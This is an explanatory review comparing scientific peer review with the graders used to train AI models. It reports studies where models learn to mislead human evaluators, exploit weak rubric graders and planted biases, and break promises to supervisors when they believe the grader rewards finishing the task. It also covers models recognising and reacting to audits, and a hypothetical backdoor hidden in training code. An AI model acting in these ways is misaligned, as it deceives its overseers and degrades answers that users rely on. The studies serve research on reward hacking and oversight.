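After training, false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions with the specialized reward model, and by 18.3 points in programming. Evaluators had caught 59% of wrong reading answers before training, but caught only 35% afterward. Harder questions cannot explain the change, because these figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators spent the same amount of time or slightly more on the trained models' work. The share of correct answers hardly changed.

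The kinds of errors changed too. Students checking a program often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The catch-rate model predicts this shift toward errors that judges don't look for.

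### The reanalysis

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether the experiment used ordinary training. They had planned to build on it, but found two serious problems when they read its code.

The reward model for the reading task received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument written by the model being trained. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the full and shortened versions and estimated that about 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, so a persuasive argument was almost its only way to earn a higher score.

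Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model that could process longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from about 49% to more than 70%, whereas accuracy had not improved in the original experiment.

When the researchers shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell while the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or the wording of its instructions, as well as on the missing text.

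The original authors replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they had not told the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, which bear on its claim to have studied a standard procedure.

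After this exchange, the 24.1-point rise is weak evidence about training in which both the grader and the model have the material they need. The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults accounted for most of the effect. They did not rerun that task or repeat the part of the study with live evaluators.

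The reading experiment is still relevant to peer review because a reward model without the story is much like a referee without the data. When the story was available, the same kind of training produced more accurate answers, much as John Carlisle found far more false data in clinical trials once he had the patients' records. Access to the story also let the model find the right answer as well as argue for one.

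### A weak grader and a strong one

Experiments from 2026 grade models with rubrics, which are now common in training for medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of the same model, some with a cheap, weak AI grader (GPT-4o mini) and others with a more expensive, stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Other AI models wrote the rubrics. The team ran the experiment in both medicine and science, with about 19,800 science questions.

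The two graders did not differ much on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' judgments with those of medical and science experts on whether answers met about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with the experts, the weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and the strong grader scored 80 in both. The three AI models on the reference panel scored 79 to 81, about the same as the strong grader.

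Training made the difference much larger. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied in an answer, and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| New credits that the panel rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

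By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the apparent improvements were false. That share may have risen partly because real improvements ran out, which would raise it even if the number of false ones stayed the same. But the model's answers also eventually got worse on HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written criteria. The model improved for the first 200 steps of training and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak grader's scores kept rising. Larger models showed the same growth in false improvements.

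The strong grader did not solve the problem either. AI judges comparing medical answers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The grader applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things.

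### Two sets of physicians' criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study with the question about a baby's fever, found a similar reversal with criteria that physicians had written. Its researchers trained a small model on AI-written medical rubrics, scoring each answer by adding up the points for each criterion. They then tested the model with two sets of criteria from HealthBench. One set lists what a good answer to each specific question should contain. The other contains general standards that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

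| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score on question-specific criteria | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Score on consensus standards | 54.1 | 26.0 |

Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and the same AI judge applied them, so having experts write the criteria does not guarantee a useful measure. A developer who looked only at the question-specific score would have reported progress. The untrained model did have an advantage on the consensus standards, because its cautious answers broke few of them while missing most of the question-specific requirements.

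The researchers also had AI judges compare medical answers without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and another in 94%. For science answers, the same two judges preferred it in 1% and 90%, so a single AI judge's preference means little.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the training score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it. Even before training, the score therefore favored an answer that named one more relevant item but left out the most important advice.

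Mahmoud and colleagues attribute such losses to what rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the loss to adding up the points, and tested this by changing one thing at a time. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left the consensus score almost unchanged, at 27.1. Keeping the criteria word for word, but giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, raised the score to 34.9. Asking the grader for a single overall mark raised it to 36.7. Adding up the points therefore explains part of the loss, but 36.7 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can still gain by adding material that no criterion penalizes.

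Results also differed by field. In comparable tests, training with added points lowered the score for appropriate answers by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Planting a bias in the grader

In most training runs, nobody can tell how much of a rising score comes from real improvement and how much from the grader's preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by adding a preference of their own. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, which earned the answer a bonus. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. Because the researchers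 recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could see when the model began earning the bonus at the expense of its rubric score.

The researchers tested each feature on health questions and on a test of following instructions. In six of the eight combinations, the total score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance, which may be why it never learned to exploit it. A grader's weakness does no harm in training until the model happens to produce something that exploits it. The grievance studies hoaxers, by contrast, could read the literature and work out what reviewers would like.

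When the problem appeared, it began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric makes good answers more common, and these features with them, so the model encounters the bonus sooner. The pattern rests on only six cases, but it could apply to human graders too. Length and references often accompany careful work, so a hurried judge can reasonably use them as clues, and a model can easily learn to produce them.

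The damage depended on which feature earned a bonus. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it from 42.8 to only 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Learning what the grader wants

Besides particular habits such as self-praise, training may teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. On ordinary tasks, this is hard to distinguish from doing what users or developers want, because a good grader rewards the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by making models believe that the grader and the developer disagreed.

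Researchers worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

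| How often the model broke its promise | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about its grader changed its behavior by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. The later version followed the grader in both cases, which went against what it had learned about its developer's wishes. On average across 14 coding tests, the same tendency also grew when the grader and developer disagreed about trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

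The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it trained on any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Most of the effect came from believing that the grader wanted honesty. A model that follows its grader will behave honestly if it thinks the grader insists on it, but it may behave dishonestly when it thinks nobody is grading or the grader won't notice. Højmark and colleagues caution that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents may have influenced the models. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scored code, so the experiment does not show how a model would treat a physician or scientist who graded its work.

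### Who did the grading

Experts had a much smaller part in these experiments than the phrase "expert-graded reward" might suggest.

| Experiment | Source of the training score | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models fitted to people's ratings; simple tests for programs | Live evaluators with relevant experience, compared with known correct answers |
| Chandna and colleagues | A reward model fitted to people's preferences | Known correct answers |
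| Mahmoud and colleagues | AI-written rubrics and an AI grader | A panel of AI models, which the team had compared with experts on other answers |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | AI-written rubrics and an AI grader | Physician-written criteria and an AI judge |
| Wang and colleagues | Rubrics (physician-written for the health questions), an AI judge and a planted bias | The same score without the planted bias |
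| Højmark and colleagues | Automated graders | The model's behavior |

None of these studies used live specialists to grade answers during training or to judge the trained model's answers afterwards. None compared the errors that remain after expert grading with those that remain after grading by lay people. Wen and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not study more or less capable evaluators.

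The closest available evidence is Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong AI graders. The catch-rate model predicts that better judges miss fewer errors, but that a larger share of the errors they miss lie in blind spots. The strong grader wrongly credited only about a seventh as many criteria as the weak one, which fits the first prediction, but the mix of its mistakes was nearly the same. Across all runs, 36% of false credits were given for meeting only part of a criterion, 35% for something the answer never stated, and 29% for a merely related point. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the strong grader seems to have reduced all three kinds of mistake by about the same factor.

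This is weak evidence against the second prediction. The three categories describe how the grader erred, so they would not show a shift in the model's errors from wrong doses to wrong diagnoses. The count also includes only mistakes that the AI panel recognized, so it omits any error that both the panel and the training grader missed.

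## How far the comparison with peer review holds

The record of peer review may be a poor guide to AI training. Expert judgment could be better than a list of its failures suggests, and training differs from publishing in ways that change how much a judge's mistake matters. Jan Leike finds peer review encouraging. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposes that AI systems produce most alignment research while people, with AI help, judge it. The plan depends on research being easier to judge than to do, and Leike supports this by comparing the hours that go into writing and reviewing a NeurIPS paper.

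### Is judging easier than doing?

Judging something is often clearly easier than producing it. A soccer fan can see which team is winning without being able to play, and a shopper can compare two phones without being able to build either. Most computer scientists also believe that, for a large class of problems, checking a solution is fundamentally easier than finding one.

Academic research is a harder case, but Leike uses NeurIPS to argue that the principle still holds. Reviewers spend about a hundredth as much time on a paper as its authors do, yet two separate committees made the same decision on 77% of papers. Leike reports that they agreed on 94% of the papers chosen for special presentation.

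Leike also gives examples where judging is difficult. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label promises, because testing it takes laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market. A referee who has the manuscript but not the data is in much the same position.

### Two committees, one paper

The 77% comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organizers sent a random tenth of submissions to two committees, which did not know about the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence ran a similar experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

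| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Same decision from both committees | 74% | 77% |
| Same decision expected by chance | About 64% | 65% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |

Chance agreement is high because NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of its submissions, and even committees deciding at random would usually both reject a paper. In 2021 the two committees both accepted only 99 papers. The agreement figure also includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees agreed on 73% of papers, compared with 61% expected by chance.

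The 94% figure is even less informative. One committee picked 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, with only three papers on both lists. Random picks would also have produced about 94% agreement, because each committee left out nearly every paper. In 26 of the 54 cases where one committee picked a paper for special presentation, the other rejected it outright.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the organizers asked committee members about the split decisions, about half of the responses called the paper borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that disagreement falls from 23% to 16% if decisions that a committee marked as close to the line count as matching. Authors also knew about the experiment, and some put more effort into answering the more positive set of reviews, which may have increased the disagreement.

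In other cases, though, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the methods that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it judged that each had a fatal flaw.

Reviewers seem to be better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later and found that reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the accepted papers (0.05), but a weak but real one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Citations measure influence rather than correctness, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. However, the 2021 committees also had difficulty ranking strong papers when they chose some for special presentation.

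This matters for AI training because once a model is competent, all 16 of its answers to a question may be acceptable, and the update then depends on which ones the grader rates slightly higher. If experts are bad at ranking good work, their scores will become less useful as the model improves. Nobody has tested whether the pattern at NeurIPS holds for graded answers.

### Agreement and accuracy

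The rate of agreement between judges limits how high their average accuracy can be, but even perfect agreement would not show that they were right. Suppose every paper has a correct verdict and two committees agree on 77% of papers. In each disagreement exactly one committee is wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 88.5%. But both could be wrong whenever they agree, which would make their average accuracy 11.5%.

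Judges who share a blind spot can agree with each other and still be wrong, because their mistakes are not independent. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, which would agree with each other but make worthless decisions. If two committees did make mistakes independently, 77% agreement would be reassuring. On yes-or-no questions with equally likely answers, it would imply that each committee was right about 87% of the time.

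Cortes and Lawrence add that if judges are going to make errors, inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones. A good paper that one committee rejects by chance can be accepted elsewhere, but if every committee has the same prejudice, a whole type of paper goes unpublished.

Tests of AI judges often use expert opinion as the answer key, so they have the same limitation. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 1,099 machine learning proposals and the soundness scores that ICLR reviewers gave the original papers. A model could do well on such a test partly by reproducing the reviewers' blind spots.

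### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts agree about the kind of work that Leike hopes to automate. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

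Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgments that a researcher was strongly confident about after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

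This is the same figure as at NeurIPS, but chance agreement here is only 50%, so the safety researchers did better than the NeurIPS committees. However, these pairs were selected as the clearest cases, and a model in training would also need grades for the unclear ones.

More time might have helped a little. Each researcher had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more for discussion. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, and slower reading could have prevented those. Another 23% came from different predictions about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, which a more careful reading of the proposal wouldn't have settled.

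AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

One cause was that the models favored whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to concentrate on this. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Training against such a grader would reward proposals for echoing the question.

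A low score on TASTE means a model disagrees with these researchers, who may be wrong. The labels record which proposals the researchers preferred, not which ones would have worked.

### Work made to pass inspection

NeurIPS reviewers mostly read papers by people who believed their own results. Leike warns that work built to defeat a judge may be much harder to evaluate. Programs that play the board game Go better than any human still lose to simple tricks that exploit their weaknesses. In Leike's example from AI research, a malicious system chooses the "random" numbers in training code to plant a hidden behavior in the model. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would find nothing wrong with the code.

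Leike also leaves open how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it when the judge cannot try it out. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could take less effort than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes failures that can occur even if an AI has no hostile aims. The AI may cheat on the test people use to measure its work, or tell its judges what they already believe. The judges may also have no idea how to evaluate its output.

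Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Scientists do both. When they read a colleague's paper, they also have reason to think that the colleague was trying to find the truth, which makes a superficial reading less risky. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI model, so they have to rely more on their reading of the work itself. This weakens Leike's argument that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, they couldn't make progress on it by themselves either. People may be able to evaluate each other's research well enough and still struggle to evaluate a model's.

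Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic. The immediate goal is research as good as that of top human experts, which is easier to judge than superhuman research. Companies that want to automate biology or engineering also face many of the same problems, so they have a commercial reason to solve them.

### Where training is riskier than publishing

**Attempts and feedback.** If a certain style of abstract raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 30%, an author would need about 1,250 submissions with that style and 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run graded about a million answers in a day and a half, a rate at which 2,500 answers take five or six minutes.

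Randomness gives peer review some protection, because authors can't learn small preferences from a few noisy decisions. In training, random errors largely average out over many answers, while a grader's consistent preferences remain. Rare tricks also turn up more often in training. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a weakness in the grader, five attempts have a 0.05% chance of including one, but a million answers would include about 100.

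Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what we would expect from dense feedback by an imperfect grader. Dense feedback from a good grader would likewise speed up real improvement, so the grader's quality matters more when feedback is dense.

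**Reputation.** A researcher caught inventing data may lose their career, whereas a model gets a lower score. Developers can set the penalty, but it has to be large if detection is poor. Suppose an invented reference earns one point when the grader misses it, and the grader catches one in ten. Inventing references raises the model's score on average unless the penalty exceeds nine points. If the grader also mistakes 2% of real references for invented ones, that penalty lowers an honest answer's score by an average of 0.18 points per reference, and the model may learn to leave references out.

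Careers also tempt people to cheat, for example by buying papers from paper mills, whereas a model has no promotion to gain. It also has no famous name to influence the judges if developers hide which model wrote each answer. On balance, the lack of a reputation probably makes training riskier, because the model is still under pressure to raise its score.

Experts judge work partly by signs of care, which a model can easily imitate. A model can also make unfamiliar errors, the "alien mistakes" that Bowkis and colleagues describe. For both reasons, experts will probably catch a smaller share of errors at first, though they can learn.

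There is some evidence that polished writing doesn't completely fool expert judges. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with work that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts noticed a weakness despite the good writing, although "expected success" is their own prediction.

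### Where developers have an advantage over journals

Developers can keep the full record of an AI agent's work and rerun the work on fresh data, whereas a journal has to ask authors for their records, as John Carlisle did. This makes AI work easier to judge, as long as somebody uses the records.

Developers can also choose their graders, pay them and give them as long as they need, while journals depend on volunteers who can spare a few hours. But there are so many answers that experts can grade only a sample. At ten minutes each, a million answers would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

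Journals plant errors in papers only in occasional experiments, but AI developers could do something similar routinely. A developer can mix answers with known flaws into a grader's work to measure how many the grader catches, or give the model questions with known answers to see whether it has really improved. The second kind of test works less well if the model recognizes it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this problem in Anthropic's audits of its own models. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behavior changed as a result. A medical question with a known answer would probably look less like a test than an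 audit scenario does.

Finally, developers can start again. If they discover that a grader rewards the wrong thing, they can correct it and retrain an earlier copy of the model. Journals can retract a false paper but can't remove its influence from all the research that relied on it. Developers therefore have a large advantage over science, but someone must first notice the problem, and the new run will reward the model for exploiting any weaknesses the corrected grader still has.

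### Correction through later use

Researchers who try to use a false result can help expose it after reviewers have missed the error, as happened with Schön's transistors and the STAP cells. False results that nobody uses can go undetected indefinitely, and even important ones may take years to expose.

AI models' work also varies in how easily its faults show up in use. A company that runs a program every day will soon find many of its faults. A chatbot's developer seldom finds out whether a patient who followed its advice got better, and a patient who did might have recovered anyway. Advice about how to control AI systems more capable than today's can't be tested in use until those systems exist, when a mistake could be very harmful.

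Carlsmith sorts research in a similar way. Some tasks have a clear number to improve. In ordinary science, experiments and formal reasoning help settle disputes, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, people can mostly only think and argue, and they continue to disagree. The table extends this idea to AI tasks in general.

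| Task | What can reveal a wrong answer | Peer review as a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in a formal language | Software that checks every step | Poor |
| Code with thorough tests | Running it | Poor |
| Experimental research | Repeating the experiment | Partial |
| Medical or legal advice | Outcomes, which are slow and hard to interpret | Close |
| Long-term safety plans, philosophy | Mostly further argument | Very close |

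For tasks at the top of the table, an answer that only looks right fails the check, even if it would have persuaded many experts. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can give such tasks even to AIs they don't trust. That depends on how good the check is, as the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed.

Moving tasks up the table is only partly possible. frmsaul notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to measure, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. High scores on measurable tasks also don't guarantee good work elsewhere. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities,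 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Many answers belong in more than one row. In the sodium bicarbonate question, software could confirm that the full correction is 780 mEq, but the advice to begin with about 150 mEq depends on medical judgment.

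## Checks that catch what expert judges miss

Trained referees catch only slightly more errors, so journals and researchers have also tried changing the review process. They have moved the decision to an earlier stage, given judges more material or a narrower task, and brought in judges with different skills. AI developers can borrow most of these methods and can also change how grades affect a model's training.

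### Deciding before the results exist

*The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the two stages of peer review for a registered report. Authors first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, so referees can still improve the design. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the authors follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Referees check this in the second stage, when editors may not reject the paper because of new doubts about its methods. A parapsychology journal used this format for 17 years until 1992, but mainstream journals only adopted it in 2013.

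Researchers who submit a registered report don't need a significant result to get published, and referees can't favor one. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) checked whether the first hypothesis in each of 223 psychology papers was supported. It was in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a 44% success rate means that about half of the hypotheses were true.

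Authors choose whether to submit a registered report, though, which makes the comparison less clear. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors may use the format for riskier hypotheses, because they know the journal will publish the paper even if the hypothesis isn't supported, and that careful researchers may be more likely to choose it. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching papers doesn't ensure that their authors are equally careful, however, and O'Mahony says further research is needed to establish the cause.

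Another comparison suggests that the early decision matters more than the written plan. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post a plan before the study, but journals still decide whether to publish after seeing the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but not a lower share of positive results. Earlier comparisons had found a lower share, but they counted registered reports as preregistered studies.

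To apply this in AI training, a developer could grade an agent's analysis plan before giving it the data, then reward it for following the plan and reporting the outcome accurately. This would suit agents like those Gunsilius and colleagues tested, which often chose an analysis based on its result. A developer can enforce the order by withholding the data, while a journal has to trust that authors haven't already run the study. The method would help little with a medical question, where there is no later result to hide from the grader. Graders could also reward plans that only look rigorous.

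### More material and narrower tasks

Giving judges the underlying records can have a large effect, as John Carlisle's checks of clinical trials showed, but the records are only useful if someone can work with them. Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis of 35 registered reports with shared data and code. Other researchers could reproduce the results of 57% of them, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in an earlier analysis.

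A checklist changes what judges look for. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) is the study of 119 medical manuscripts in which beginners outperformed the usual reviewers. The beginners used COBPeer, an online tool that divides eight reporting topics into specific points, and checked whether the manuscript covered each one. For a ninth topic, they compared the trial's main outcome with the one its authors had publicly registered. Chauvin and colleagues asked them to spend no more than 30 minutes on this.

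| | Usual reviewers | Beginners with COBPeer |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting correctly flagged | 20% | 86% |
| Complete reporting wrongly flagged | 23% | 39% |
| Changed main outcome correctly flagged | 11% | 61% |
| Unchanged main outcome wrongly flagged | 2% | 23% |

A changed main outcome can be a sign of p-hacking, and a referee who reads only the manuscript will not see it. The beginners caught far more of these changes because they had to open the register, but they also raised many more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 trials changed their main outcome. At these rates, the beginners would correctly flag 12 of them and wrongly flag about 18 of the other 80, so most of their flags would be wrong. The usual reviewers would flag about two trials correctly and two wrongly.

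Some of the false alarms about reporting may have been real but minor gaps, because the specialists who set the standard counted an omission only if it would hinder a later review of the evidence. Chauvin and colleagues suggest having beginners check the reporting first so that experienced referees can concentrate on the science.

Finding more omissions doesn't necessarily lead to a better published paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the 2016 meta-analysis, also pooled two randomized trials of checklists and found no improvement in the final manuscripts. Authors may not act on reviewers' comments, or reviewers may treat a checklist as an extra chore when it is only one part of the review.

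A rubric is already a checklist, so adding a checklist to AI training changes little. The more useful lesson from COBPeer is to compare the answer with a separate record. A grader could compare an agent's report with its original plan or with the log of every analysis it ran. But with false alarms this common, a flag should lead to a closer look instead of an automatic penalty, or training would often penalize honest work.

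### Asking for a forecast

Referees usually say whether a journal should publish a paper. Researchers have also asked people to predict whether a result would appear again if someone repeated the study, and a later experiment can check that prediction. In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay, say, $1 if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% will buy at 40 cents and expect to gain 20 cents per share. Trading moves the price toward the group's combined estimate, and traders who recognize weak studies make money.

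The SCORE project also collected forecasts of its replications from a market and from a second method, repliCATS. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes people's forecasts as reasonably accurate. It also reports that different measures of a finding's credibility were only weakly related, so a good forecast can't replace checking the data and the analysis.

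Predicting whether a finding will replicate may not require much expertise. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023), experts and novices did not differ significantly in accuracy, and their judgments were moderately correlated (0.48). People outside the field can see many signs of a weak result, such as a small sample or a surprising claim. Because their judgments are correlated, the two groups may also make some of the same mistakes.

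Forecasts could help with grading AI-written research proposals, since different predictions about how a technique would perform caused some of the disagreement in the TASTE study. A developer could ask graders for such predictions, run a random sample of the proposed experiments, and give more weight to graders whose predictions were more accurate. Graders wouldn't know which proposals the developer would test, so they would have a reason to take every forecast seriously. This method can't help with proposals that nobody can test yet.

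### Specialists in a different subject

The 2016 meta-analysis found a clearer benefit from adding a statistician to the usual referees. In two randomized trials at the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica, this raised the quality of the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average paper reviewed by a statistician would score higher than about 72% of papers that weren't.

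Together, the trials analyzed only 105 manuscripts, and one lost almost half its manuscripts before the final assessment. The quality scale also measured how clearly and fully authors described their research, not whether it was right. But the result makes sense, because a statistician is likely to notice different problems from the other referees.

Similarly, developers could divide the grading of an answer among people with different knowledge. For the sodium bicarbonate question, a pharmacist could check the dose while a physician judged whether the advice suited the patient.

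### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI systems can also review papers, and they cost much less than human experts. For *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), researchers created 713 test cases by having AI models insert errors that undermined the main claims of machine learning papers. They then asked five models to identify the faulty passages. The best, GPT-5, had the right passage among its first three guesses in 19% of cases and among its first ten in 39%.

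Later systems have done better on other tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors harder to catch, partly by deleting important information. The best of eleven systems, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, then caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

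All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration and a statement that all measures, conditions and exclusions had been reported. Without that statement, readers can't rule out p-hacking, and none of the systems flagged this. The short version of the song experiment by Simmons and colleagues was also misleading because of what it left out. One possible remedy, based on COBPeer's specific questions, is to tell reviewers exactly what information a paper should contain.

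The BMJ's reviewers found only about 30% of planted major errors, but the papers, the errors and the number of comments were all different. The best AI system made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether comments about anything other than the planted errors were correct. A human who listed 51 possible problems would probably catch more errors too, and raise more false alarms.

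In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues measured both. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers unaltered copies. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that three systems caught when given similar detailed instructions. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several AI models with software for checking calculations and always reads the cited papers. Claude Code could also run programs and download papers.

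| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 71% | 74% |
| General, such as contradictions | 73% | 56% | 82% |
| All errors | 61% | 61% | 71% |

Claude Code could download cited papers but never did. Skepthical was required to check them, which probably explains much of its lead on citations, although it also used models from more companies. In machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature better, Skepthical had no such lead. There, GPT-5.5 caught 81% of all errors and Skepthical caught 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

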